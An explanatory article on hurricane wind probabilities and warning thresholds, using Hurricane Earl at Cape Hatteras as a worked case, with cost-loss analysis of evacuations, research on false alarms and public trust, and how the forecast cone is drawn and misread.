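Hurricane Earl moved up the East Coast in 2010, roughly parallel to the North Carolina shore, so a small shift in its track would determine whether its strongest winds reached the barrier islands of the Outer Banks. The table gives the five-day chances at Cape Hatteras from Brennan's chart.

| Advisory | Time (Eastern) | Hurricane-force winds | Tropical-storm-force winds |
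|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Aug. 29, 5 a.m. | 4% | 20% |
| 20 | Aug. 30, 5 a.m. | 4% | 23% |
| 21 | Aug. 30, 11 a.m. | 9% | 33% |
| 22 | Aug. 30, 5 p.m. | 11% | 46% |
| 23 | Aug. 30, 11 p.m. | 14% | 56% |
| 24 | Aug. 31, 5 a.m. | 13% | 55% |
| 25 | Aug. 31, 11 a.m. | 12% | 54% |
| 26 | Aug. 31, 5 p.m. | 15% | 62% |
| 27 | Aug. 31, 11 p.m. | 16% | 63% |
| 28 | Sept. 1, 5 a.m. | 21% | 69% |
| 29 | Sept. 1, 11 a.m. | 23% | 79% |
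| 30 | Sept. 1, 5 p.m. | 36% | 90% |
| 31 | Sept. 1, 11 p.m. | 28% | 91% |
| 32 | Sept. 2, 5 a.m. | 36% | 95% |
| 33 | Sept. 2, 11 a.m. | 13% | 98% |
| 34 | Sept. 2, 5 p.m. | 19% | 99% |
| 35 | Sept. 2, 11 p.m. | 1% | 99% |
| 36 | Sept. 3, 5 a.m. | 0% | 99% |

On August 28, the chance of hurricane-force winds was zero. It climbed over the next two days as the forecast track moved west. Forecasters issued the hurricane watch during advisories 23 to 27, when the chance was 12 to 16%, and the warning around advisory 28 or 29, when it was 21 to 23%. Both ranges are close to the averages for places under those alerts.

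The chance peaked at 36% on the afternoon of September 1, when the forecast put Earl's center about 50 nautical miles east of the cape 36 hours later. It was 36% again the next morning. Then Earl began to turn north, and six hours later the chance was 13%. By 11 p.m. Earl was turning east of due north and the chance was 1%.

Several places on the Outer Banks reported sustained tropical-storm-force winds. The strongest was about 69 mph, at Rodanthe, and a few gusts reached hurricane force. The cape got the tropical storm conditions that had been nearly certain for a day and a half, but the hurricane warning was a false alarm because sustained winds fell about 5 mph short of hurricane force. One storm can't show whether the 36% probability was accurate, since events with that probability should fail to happen nearly two times in three.

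A study by Declan Crowe and colleagues, included in Berg's 2024 talk, found that alerts did no worse when a storm ran along the coast, though Earl might suggest otherwise. Of the stretches of US coast that forecasters put under any wind alert, 87% got at least tropical-storm-force winds, whether or not the storm's track was parallel to the shore. But the study covered only storms that made landfall, which leaves out the parallel storms most likely to produce false alarms, those that stayed at sea. It also counted a hurricane warning as correct if only tropical-storm-force winds arrived, a standard by which Earl's warning on the Outer Banks was a success.

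### Why cancelling needs a lower threshold than issuing

Suppose forecasters had put Cape Hatteras under an alert whenever its chance of hurricane-force winds was at least 14%, and lifted it whenever the chance fell below that. According to the table, they would have issued the alert at 11 p.m. on August 30 and lifted it six hours later. They would have reissued it on the afternoon of August 31, lifted it on the morning of September 2, reissued it that afternoon, and lifted it for good at 11 p.m. They would have issued and lifted the alert three times in three days, though the storm was a threat nearly the whole time.

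The first cancellation would have followed a drop from 14% to 13%, about the size of the random noise in the simulation. People boarding up their windows would have stopped, and some who had left might have driven home.

A rule with two thresholds avoids this. With Mainelli and colleagues' thresholds, the alert would have begun at 5 p.m. on August 30, when the chance reached 11%, and ended at 5 a.m. on September 3, when it fell below 1%. These times are based on five-day chances, and the alert might have begun later with their shorter periods. A household thermostat works the same way, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that it doesn't keep switching on and off.

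The gap between the thresholds for issuing and lifting an alert has to be wider than the forecast's ordinary swings. An alert issued at 15% and lifted below 14% would still have been lifted and reissued on September 2, when Earl's chance went from 36% to 13% to 19% within 12 hours.

A low cancelling threshold makes alerts last longer than the current forecast alone would justify. For Earl, a single threshold of 10% would also have produced one unbroken alert, and it would have ended only six hours sooner. Mainelli and colleagues based the low cancelling threshold on practice, because they found that chances were much smaller when forecasters lifted alerts than when they issued them.

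### Ways to set the numbers

One way to set a threshold is to base it on forecasters' past decisions. *Objective tropical cyclone warning guidance using Monte Carlo wind speed probabilities* (Schumacher, DeMaria and colleagues, 2010) compared official alerts from 2004 to 2008 with the probabilities at the time and found a strong statistical relationship. This makes the approach feasible, but the resulting threshold would reproduce any excess caution or boldness in the forecasters' decisions.

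DeMaria and Kidder began this way but changed their method after forecasters at the center commented on their program. In the revised version, they chose a lead time and a hit rate, which is the share of places with dangerous winds that had been under an alert. The program calculated the thresholds that would achieve both. They used the official lead times of 48 and 36 hours and the hit rate of the center's warnings over the previous five years. On the same five years of US landfalls, the program's false alarm rate was a little lower than the forecasters'. This result is only mildly encouraging because the developers tuned and tested the program on the same storms.

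Their method can also directly test whether alerts could go out earlier. If the required hit rate is too high or the lead time too long, the thresholds fall so low that there are too many false alarms for the alerts to be practical. With the forecast errors of 2011, DeMaria and Kidder found that lead times could not be much longer than the official ones. Track forecasts have improved a great deal since then, so the answer may well be different today.

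Santos and colleagues tried a third approach, scoring every threshold from 0 to 100% by its hits and false alarms. They found that the best threshold depends heavily on which score is used. An invented example with 1,000 places, 20 of which will get hurricane-force winds, shows why.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 19 | 12 |
| Misses | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms | 100 | 20 |
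| Places rightly left without an alert | 880 | 960 |
| Share of affected places alerted | 95% | 60% |
| Share of unaffected places alerted | 10% | 2% |
| Threat score | 0.16 | 0.30 |

One common method looks for the threshold that comes closest to alerting all the affected places and none of the others. It favors the low threshold here, because 100 false alarms seem few compared with the 880 places that correctly received no alert. The threat score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. It leaves out the 880, so false alarms count for more and the high threshold scores better. Hurricane-force winds miss most of the coast most of the time, which is why the first method gave Santos and colleagues very low thresholds. They preferred the threat score, but it also rests on an unstated judgment that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Whether they are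 depends on how much protection costs and how much harm it prevents.

A sensible threshold is also lower for forecasts that look further ahead. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities* includes the Miami office's list of the chances of hurricane-force winds in a given 12-hour period that people should treat as significant. They are 25% for the first period, 15% for the third, 10% for the fifth and 4% for the tenth, which ends five days ahead. At that range, the possible tracks are so spread out that even the places in most danger have a small chance in any one period. A 25% threshold for every period would produce no alert until the storm was close.

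### The Wind Hazard Recommender

The center now has a tool, the Wind Hazard Recommender, that applies such thresholds to live forecasts. *Probabilistic Guidance for Tropical Cyclone Inland Wind Watches and Warnings* (Camposano, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses wind speed probabilities to recommend where to issue each type of alert. Each type has its own threshold for issuing and a lower one for cancelling, and further constraints keep the recommendations steady from one advisory to the next. Before this tool, forecasters typically worked from the single official forecast and their own sense of how wrong it might be.

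The tool also helps offices coordinate. Two offices that judge the same uncertainty differently can leave a gap or a jump at the boundary between their alerts, so the tool gives them a shared recommendation to start from.

The center ran test exercises in 2021 and 2022, including one in March 2022 (Hogsett and Sippel, 2023, *Hurricane and Ocean Testbed (HOT)*). In 2023 the Weather Service built the Recommender into its forecasters' workstations. That season the center used it operationally in the eastern Pacific and experimentally in the Atlantic. Camposano and colleagues compared some of its recommendations with what happened.

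Berg told the National Hurricane Conference that by April 2026 the center was sending local offices preliminary wind probabilities and recommendations to help with inland alerts. Berg gave no percentages for the thresholds, saying only that they "tend to be low". Berg explained that risk is the product of probability, consequence and vulnerability, so a small chance of a disaster can justify an alert. The best public guide to the thresholds is the 10% that Mainelli and colleagues proposed, though the current values may differ and probably vary by type of alert.

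The Recommender does not replace the forecaster. Berg's list of things to consider includes whether the official forecast is likely to change at the next advisory, and whether the current storm is harder to predict than past errors would suggest. Any rule built on these probabilities is weak on the second point, because the simulated storms come mostly from the errors of the past five years. A storm that is uncertain in an unusual way can get a misleadingly precise probability.

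### Alerts or percentages

In 1983, the Weather Service chose to publish probabilities alongside watches and warnings instead of replacing the alerts. According to Mainelli and colleagues, officials felt that the familiar alerts suited the general public, while people with more complex decisions, such as whether to order evacuations, could use the probabilities. DeMaria (2009) notes that the alerts gave this second group no direct link to a probability.

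A plain alert makes the most sense when many people have to act together. Schools, employers and households can all act on a hurricane warning without first agreeing on how much risk is too much. A new hurricane warning also sets off an emergency message on mobile phones in the area, and a system like that requires a yes-or-no decision.

Hurricane warnings cover very different levels of risk. Cape Hatteras had a 21 to 23% chance of hurricane-force winds when it came under a warning for Earl. In the last day before Katrina's landfall, a hurricane warning covered places along the forecast track where those winds were almost certain. Probabilities also vary widely within a single warned area, so a resident who knows only that there is a warning can't tell whether they are near the middle of the area or its edge.

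Percentages solve that problem, but people can easily dismiss them. The National Hurricane Center urges users to consider the consequences of being unprepared even when the chance at their location is only 5 or 10%. The advice is sound, but readers need to know it to make sense of the number, whereas a warning has it built in. For the public, it is probably better for forecasters to set an alert from the probabilities and make the number available to anyone who wants it.

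Officials have more to gain from the percentages themselves. A city that needs 72 hours to evacuate can't wait for a 48-hour watch. *Integrated Warning Team IWT Effective Hurricane Messaging*, a Florida training course from the Governor's Hurricane Conference, lists wind speed probabilities among the tools for use more than two days ahead, before any watches or warnings are issued. An organization can also set a threshold to suit its own costs. American military bases have graded levels of readiness for tropical cyclones, and in 2009 Schumacher and colleagues tested guidance that tied those levels to wind speed probabilities. Military users in the western Pacific received it well.

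The Florida course advises officials to follow the trend, since a rising chance means a rising local risk. But during Earl, the chance at Cape Hatteras fell for 12 hours on August 31 before it more than doubled, so an official who relaxed when it fell would have lost half a day. A trigger fixed before the season makes this mistake less likely.

However, officials may soon have to reconsider the probabilities at which they act. In *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, Hogsett and Santos describe a new version of the probability model that calculates winds every 5 kilometers instead of every 50, with a public trial planned for 2027 and full use in 2028. The center is also exploring the chance that a given wind will occur anywhere in a neighborhood, and has shown examples for whole counties and states. The same forecast gives a higher probability for a larger area. A county that now acts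 at a 10% chance for its main town would act much more often if it applied that threshold to the whole county.

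## Weighing false alarms against missed storms

A county that prepares every time its chance of hurricane-force winds reaches 10% will usually prepare for winds that never arrive. This can still be the best policy, because unnecessary preparation normally costs far less than being unprepared when a storm hits. Under the cost-loss rule, protection is worthwhile when the probability of the event is higher than the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would prevent.

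### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of protecting, L the loss that protection prevents if the storm hits, and p the probability of a hit. A hit also causes some damage, U, that protection can't prevent, such as flooding in houses that nobody can move.

| | Storm hits | Storm misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | C + U | C | C + pU |
| Do nothing | L + U | 0 | pL + pU |

Protecting a town costs C and prevents a loss of L if the storm hits, which has probability p. A hit also causes damage U that protection can't prevent. Protecting is cheaper on average when C + pU < pL + pU. The pU terms cancel, leaving p > C/L. If an evacuation costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 in a hit, officials should order it whenever the chance of a hit is above 10%.

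The ratio also shows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes C, or 10. A miss costs L − C, or 90, because protecting in time would have cost 10 anyway. If officials acted at a probability of 10%, they would get nine false alarms for every hit, and those false alarms would waste 90 in total, the same as the cost of one miss. Officials who thought a miss and a false alarm equally bad would wait for a 50% chance, which few towns reach while there is still time to leave.

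The rule requires well-calibrated probabilities and costs and losses measured in the same units, which means putting a monetary value on lives. It also assumes that the decision maker cares only about the average cost over many storms. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a family that could lose everything in one storm may sensibly act at a lower probability, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

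Two other assumptions are more doubtful for hurricanes. As Regnier notes, the framework allows only two actions, which rules out waiting for the next forecast. It also assumes that a false alarm costs only C and doesn't affect how people respond to the next alert.

### Why households, hospitals and ports need different thresholds

Evacuating for recent hurricanes has cost households $1,500 to $3,000, according to the economist Pallab Mozumder in WBHM's *1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?* Comparing that cost with a risk to life requires a dollar value for a death. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) uses $9.39 million, following federal guidelines.

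Suppose leaving costs a person $2,000. If they live beside the water and staying through a direct hit adds a 1 in 100 risk of death, the preventable loss is $93,900 and the threshold is about 2%. In a sturdy house on high ground, the added risk might be 1 in 10,000. The preventable loss is then $939, which is less than the cost of leaving, so under this rule the person should stay even if the storm is certain to hit. These risks are invented, but they show why officials evacuate by flood zone. The rule is little help to a household that can't raise the $2,000.

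Moving patients out of hospitals and nursing homes is itself dangerous. *To evacuate or shelter in place* (2012) compared nursing home residents exposed to Hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike with residents of the same homes in the two previous years, and estimated that evacuation raised the probability of death within 90 days by about 3 to 5 percentage points. If moving everyone in a hospital would kill four patients, and staying through a direct hit would kill 20 who could have been saved, the threshold for evacuating is a 20% chance of a direct hit (4 divided by 20). Because a hospital takes a long time to empty, it may have to decide before the probability gets that high. This is a good reason to put generators above flood level, which reduces the deaths from staying.

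A port or naval base has to decide whether to send its ships to sea, which is slow and expensive, and turns out to be pointless if the storm turns away. Taylor (2007) estimated that fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina would cost $30 million to $50 million. At a 10% chance of a hit, evacuating would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least $300 million to $500 million in losses in a hit, including the value of lives saved.

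Offshore oil and gas producers have a similar problem, since they respond to hurricanes by evacuating rigs and stopping production. In *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel (2008) simulated a 50% improvement in the accuracy of 48-hour forecasts. They assumed that this would raise the chance of a strike, given a forecast of one, from 30% to 60%. The forecasts became much more valuable. The cost-loss rule suggests why. An operator with a cost-loss ratio of 40% should act on a strike forecast that is right 60% of the time but ignore one that is right 30% of the time, so the less accurate forecast is worth nothing to it.

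A public alert can't match all these thresholds. The 10% chance typical at the edges of a hurricane alert suits people whose protection costs about a tenth of what it saves. People whose protection costs a smaller share should act before the alert, and those whose protection costs a larger share can reasonably wait.

### Why a watch is useful

Suppose again that evacuating costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and that the chance of a hit is 25%. Under the cost-loss rule, officials should order the evacuation at once.

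Suppose they also have a third option. For a smaller cost, w, they can fill fuel tanks, call in staff and position buses, which lets them put off the decision until the next forecast. That forecast is equally likely to raise the chance of a hit to 50% or lower it to zero. They will evacuate, at a cost of 10, if the chance rises and stand down if it falls.

| Choice now | Expected cost |
|---|---|
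| Do nothing | 25 |
| Evacuate | 10 |
| Prepare cheaply and wait | w + 5 |

Half the time they avoid evacuating, so the expected cost of evacuation falls from 10 to 5. Preparing and waiting is the best choice if w is below 5.

A watch is the signal to take this third option. Suppose preparation costs 2 and the starting probability, p, can vary, but the next forecast will still be either 50% or zero. The chance that the forecast will rise to 50% is 2p, so preparing and waiting costs 2 + 20p on average, while doing nothing costs 100p. Preparing beats doing nothing when p is above 2.5%, and evacuating immediately beats preparing only when p is above 40%.

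Two thresholds now replace the single threshold of 10%. Officials can ask people to make easy preparations on weak evidence, and wait to ask them to evacuate until the evidence is stronger than the 10% rule requires. This is the best argument for having a watch and a warning instead of one alert. A watch followed by no storm isn't necessarily a failure, because the preparation gave officials a chance to avoid a needless evacuation.

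All this assumes that officials can still evacuate after the next forecast. If that forecast will arrive too late, and the chance of a hit then rises to 50%, officials who waited face an expected loss of 50 instead of the 10 lost by evacuating. The expected loss from waiting is then w + 25, which is always worse than losing 10 by evacuating now. They should order the evacuation at 25%, even though the storm will probably miss. New Orleans is often in this position.

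Many cases fall in between, because a late evacuation might not finish in time. If preparation costs 2 and a failed evacuation saves nobody, waiting costs 7 plus 25 times the chance of failure. That is below 10 only if the chance of failure is under 12%, so even modest doubt about getting everyone out late makes waiting a mistake.

### How much waiting for a better forecast saves

Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, extended this choice to a new decision every six hours. Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, explains how their model works:

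1. They divided the Atlantic into squares one degree of latitude and longitude on each side. From the tracks of 538 storms between 1950 and 2002, they estimated the chance that a storm in one square would be in any other square six hours later. In part of the tropics, they also accounted for the storm's direction.
2. They used these chances to calculate how likely a storm in each square was to reach a target, either Norfolk, Virginia, or Galveston, Texas.
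3. They set the cost of preparing at 10% of the preventable loss, as long as preparation began early enough. After that, the cost rose until it equaled the whole loss when the storm arrived.
4. For each square, they compared the cost of preparing now with the average cost of waiting six hours and then making the best choice.

If q(j,k) is the chance that a storm moves from square j to square k, the expected cost V(j) of a storm in square j is the smaller of C(j) and the sum of q(j,k) × V(k) over all squares k. The ordinary cost-loss rule compares C(j) with the chance of a strike and leaves out what the next forecast might show.

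Using the model to decide when to wait cut expected costs by up to 6% for Norfolk and 8% for Galveston. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, but late preparations and strikes on an unprepared target increased slightly. The total saving is much smaller than the drop in false alarms because one unprepared strike can cancel the benefit of several avoided false alarms.

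Regnier and Harr based the model's forecasts only on where past storms went, so those forecasts were much less accurate than the National Hurricane Center's. The savings with real forecasts could be larger or smaller.

How much waiting helps also depends on the place. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* (Regnier and Harr) compares an official in Miami with one in Norfolk. Each faces a Category 3 hurricane due in 36 hours, with the same 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so the official might as well order the evacuation. In Norfolk, the official could reasonably wait, because the forecast should improve dramatically within 6 to 12 hours, when the storm may have started to turn out to sea.

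Their model also suggested that shortening preparations that take more than about 40 hours would barely reduce false alarms. Regnier's later work with actual forecasts suggested that cutting six hours from such lead times could help more in some regions.

Waiting can't remove most false alarms if officials insist on evacuating before nearly every hurricane that strikes. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) is about public officials who must weigh risks to life against costly false alarms. Kim and Bickel report its main result. If officials will accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, or about three for each necessary evacuation. If each evacuation costs 10 and a necessary one prevents a loss of 100, those four evacuations cost 40 and save 100, so the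 policy is still worthwhile.

### What an evacuation costs

For years, the standard estimate of evacuation costs was a million dollars per mile of coast. According to *One Million Dollars per Mile?* (Whitehead, 2003), it was the only estimate available.

In *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times* (2010), the meteorologist Jeff Masters uses a figure of $1 million per mile of coast to estimate the savings from smaller warning areas. He reports that the average hurricane warning shrank from 455 miles of coast in the 1990s to 335 miles in 2000 to 2006, which saved $120 million per warning, or $3 billion over 25 warnings. Masters cites a 2006 paper by Aberson and colleagues for the per-mile figure, but it must be older, because Whitehead called it "often-quoted" in 2003.

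The per-mile cost figure is weak because it is the same for Miami as for a nearly empty barrier island. It also applies to every mile under a warning, although many people in a warned area never leave.

Whitehead surveyed North Carolina residents who lived through Hurricane Bonnie in 1998 about what they did then and what they would do in other storms. Evacuating the state's ocean counties would cost between $1 million and $50 million, depending on the storm's strength and the type of order. This is much less than a million dollars a mile.

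*The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) gives a later and broader estimate from mobile phone data, using nearly 44 million records of movement between neighborhoods and counties in eight southeastern states from 2018 to 2023. The researchers inferred what evacuating was worth to people from how far people traveled to escape a storm. The total for each of the 12 hurricanes studied ranged from $11 million to more than $120 million. By comparison, a 400-mile warning would cost $400 million at a million dollars a mile.

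Gellman and colleagues consider their figures conservative because they leave out expenses such as hotels. A study cited in NOAA's *Hurricanes & Tropical Cyclones* included lodging, food and transport, and estimated evacuation costs of $61 million to $77 million for coastal Texas during Hurricane Ike in 2008, or about $308 per evacuee.

In the phone study, evacuation costs averaged about a tenth of the value of the lives lost in the storm. They exceeded that value for a few less damaging storms with many evacuation orders. Those orders may still have been justified, because their costs should be compared with the deaths they prevented. Those deaths are much harder to count, since nobody knows how many more people would have died without the orders.

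An economist's working paper from July 2026 suggests that travel and lodging may be the smaller part of the cost of evacuating. Evacuated counties had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties that did not evacuate, but they also had lower personal income, lower employment and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm, probably because people in wealthier neighborhoods were slow to return. Based on mortality benefits alone, 64% of evacuation orders from 2016 to 2022 were justified. With the lasting economic costs included, only about a quarter were, although the benefits of the largest orders still far exceeded their costs.

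If this estimate is right, C is much larger than most officials assume, and they should require a higher probability before ordering a typical evacuation. They could also reduce C by letting people return sooner. But this is a single new estimate, and it depends on separating the effect of the order from the effect of the storm.

### What better forecasts are worth

Molina and Rudik used all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022 to estimate the value of better forecasts. They first checked whether forecasts affect preparation. Counties where forecasters expected hurricane-force winds received about $36 million more in federal money for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties where they expected weaker winds.

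They then compared counties with similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind was about 18 to 22 mph too low, damage was more than $220 million higher per county than where the forecast was nearly right. Since the weather was similar, the extra damage presumably came from inadequate preparation.

They modeled damage as rising with the square of the forecast error, so doubling the error quadruples the resulting damage. In their model, the value of reducing the spread of a forecast's errors is 2 × σ × β, where σ is the current spread, which averaged 1.4 meters per second, and β is the added damage per unit of squared error, about $5.5 million in counties that got hurricane-force winds. In those counties, each meter per second (about 2 mph) taken off the spread is therefore worth roughly $15 million per county per hurricane. Better forecasts had no clear value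 in counties with weaker winds.

Forecast improvements since 2007 reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane, according to the February 2026 revision of the paper. NOAA still quotes $5 billion from an earlier version. Even the lower figure is about eight times what the government's Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program spent between 2009 and 2019. But the federal spending records do not include dates, so some of the money counted as preparation may have been spent after the storm arrived.

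About 18% of the protective spending in these data went to false alarms, in counties where winds stayed below about 45 mph. That waste seems modest next to the damage from forecasts that were too low.

The value of a forecast varies between users. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), Gulati and Sampson estimated how much military bases save by preparing with a skilled forecast instead of one with no skill. The savings ranged from about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases to more than $70 million at larger ones. Their model includes injuries, at an average of $133,066 each, and the long-term effects of forecast errors.

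A better forecast can also do harm if people trust it too much. In more than 400,000 simulated evacuations of the Florida coast, smaller errors in the forecast track lowered the average cost, but casualties could rise if officials responded by evacuating too short a stretch.

### How lost trust would change the threshold

The cost-loss rule treats every storm separately. If a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next alert, it has a further cost, F. An evacuation then costs C plus F whenever the storm misses, and ordering one is worthwhile when p is greater than (C + F)/(L + F). With C at 10, L at 100 and F at 10, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

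But a missed storm can also damage trust. If that damage is M, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(L + F + M). When M is 90, nine times F, the threshold returns to 10%. An agency that raises its thresholds to protect its credibility is assuming that people resent false alarms much more, relative to misses, than the costs of each would justify.

When the Hurricane Center lengthened its lead times in 2010, Masters expected that warning more coast would make people more complacent, but he still thought the change was right. The link between false alarms and complacency is less clear than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

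### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, reports on interviews that she and Susan Cutter conducted with 323 people at the entrances of large stores less than two weeks after Fran, including 128 in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, the two South Carolina towns in the study.

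About 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. If the first false alarm had made people ignore the second order, the rate should have fallen. But Fran was the stronger storm, and the greater danger could have hidden a false alarm effect by prompting more people to leave. Most people (76%) either left both times or stayed both times.

When the interviewers asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane, 48% said it would depend, 21% said no and the rest said yes. Only a few of those who said no mentioned the recent false alarms. More of them thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both storms anyway. In Hilton Head, a traffic jam during the Bertha evacuation led some people to delay leaving so long that they never left, so a badly run evacuation may discourage people more than an unnecessary one.

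Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role in people's decisions but that officials had lost credibility. When asked for the most reliable source of information, 15 to 18% of respondents named the Weather Channel and 6 to 8% named the governor's office. The interviews took place after both evacuations, so we can't tell from them how much of that gap the false alarms caused. The study also covers only two false alarms in one summer, which is a mild test of their effect.

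### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings allow a more rigorous test because there are many more of them and most are false alarms. Economists compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). After controlling for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

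This is the most worrying result, because it concerns actual deaths. But places with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to see or forecast, and the statistics may not fully account for such differences.

A later survey looked at how residents responded to tornado warnings. People defined "false alarm" in widely different ways, and a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what its residents thought the rate was. But people in counties with higher actual rates were less likely to protect themselves.

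Four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found less cause for concern. Again, the false alarm rates that people perceived did not correlate with the actual rates in their counties. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously.

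In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought their warnings were less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of accuracy were partly related to the actual record of errors, and both false alarms and missed tornadoes counted against the system.

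### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Ripberger and colleagues asked people about a hypothetical warning, and the answers show people's attitudes better than what they would do in a real one. Casualty figures reflect what people did, but also the strength of their houses and the time of day. If the survey answers and casualty figures conflict, the evidence about behavior deserves more weight.

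Perceived false alarm rates also seem to have little to do with actual ones. Two of the tornado studies found no relationship between them at county level. A resident may remember one dramatic false alarm, or may never have learned that the county was under a warning. The actual rate can still affect people's behavior even if they don't know what it is, for example if neighbors and employers gradually stop reacting. A survey that asks only about perceptions would miss this.

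The kind of false alarm probably matters most for hurricanes. Bertha and Fran were near misses for South Carolina. People there could watch the storms approach on television, felt strong winds, and saw the damage in the next state, so they would have found it hard to conclude that there had been no danger.

Alarms that sound when there is no danger can make people less likely to act on later ones. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure warning system has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would have waited to find out whether it was real, though she knew this was probably wrong. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the Weather Service found that many residents had become complacent because the sirens seemed to sound so often, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

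Hurricane evacuations are much rarer than tornado sirens, so people have less chance to get used to ignoring them. But sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while a needless evacuation can use up a family's savings and leave it unable to pay for the next one. In the statistics, a family that stayed home for lack of money would look like one that had stopped trusting the warnings, but it would need financial help rather than more credible warnings.

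An occasional near miss therefore probably does little harm to trust, though the direct evidence for hurricanes comes largely from one season 30 years ago. It would be risky to assume the same of a system that alerts people often or warns them of dangers they can't see.

### The price of fewer false alarms

After the Joplin tornado, forecasters paid more attention to reducing false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor reports that between 2011 and 2015, the share of tornado warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%.

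For a rough idea of the trade, assume that each warning covers at most one tornado and that there are 100 tornadoes.

| | 2011 rates | 2015 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 75 | 58 |
| Tornadoes missed | 25 | 42 |
| False alarms | 203 | 135 |

The change avoided 68 false alarms and added 17 misses, or four fewer false alarms per added miss. By the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true if the missed tornadoes were mostly weak. For tornadoes that kill people, the change looks like a bad trade. The public probably wouldn't notice a drop of three percentage points.

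Experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn support that doubt. Participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using temperature forecasts and advice from a computer. Treating the roads cost money, but leaving them untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants followed the advice less, and made worse decisions, when it included many more false alarms. But lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference.

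Giving participants the probability of freezing did help. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people are more likely to trust and follow a warning that comes with a probability. A game about icy roads is very different from leaving home before a hurricane, but the likely reason applies to both. People who were told that a storm was coming may conclude that the forecasters were wrong when it misses, but they would have much less reason to if they had been told the chance was 30%.

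## Showing uncertainty on a map and how the cone is misread

Most people see a hurricane forecast's uncertainty on a map, usually as the forecast cone, a shaded area that begins at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path. The cone shows where the storm's center will probably go over the next five days, but many people read it as the area in danger. They feel safe if they live outside it or away from the line that often runs down its middle.

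These mistakes matter because so many people use the cone. The cone drew more than 70% of page views on the National Hurricane Center's website in the five days when Hurricane Irma was approaching Miami in 2017 (Henson 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*). Television stations and weather apps also show their own versions.

### How the Hurricane Center draws the cone

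The center describes the method in its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*:

1. Forecasters mark where they expect the storm's center to be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead.
2. They put a circle around each position, large enough to hold two-thirds of their track errors at that range over the previous five years.
3. They shade the area that the circles sweep out along the track, and leave the circles themselves off the map.

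The circles grow with range, which gives the cone its shape.

The two-thirds rule dates from 2007. When the center introduced the cone in 2002, each circle's radius was the average error over the previous ten years. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that the first cones covered three days and that the center added days four and five in 2003.

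At any given hour, then, the storm's center has about a one in three chance of being outside its circle. It may still be inside the cone, for example if the storm follows the forecast path but runs half a day early. But a storm has five days in which to stray, and leaving the cone even once can surprise someone. Two-thirds is therefore only a rough guide to how often the whole path stays inside the cone.

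### What the cone leaves out

The cone covers only the storm's center. At 36 hours, it reaches 56 miles to either side of the forecast track. If the center of the imaginary town's hurricane follows that track exactly, tropical-storm-force winds will reach 150 miles to either side, 94 miles beyond the cone. If the center follows the cone's edge instead, hurricane-force winds will reach 40 miles outside the cone.

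Better forecasts make this problem worse. Most of the circles that form the Atlantic cone shrank by 4 to 8% between 2025 and 2026 because track errors fell. The storms themselves did not get smaller, so more of the dangerous weather now falls outside the cone.

The cone also leaves out storm surge and rain. In 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina, far from where the storm came ashore. Even a perfect forecast of the path of Helene's center would not have shown people there how much rain to expect.

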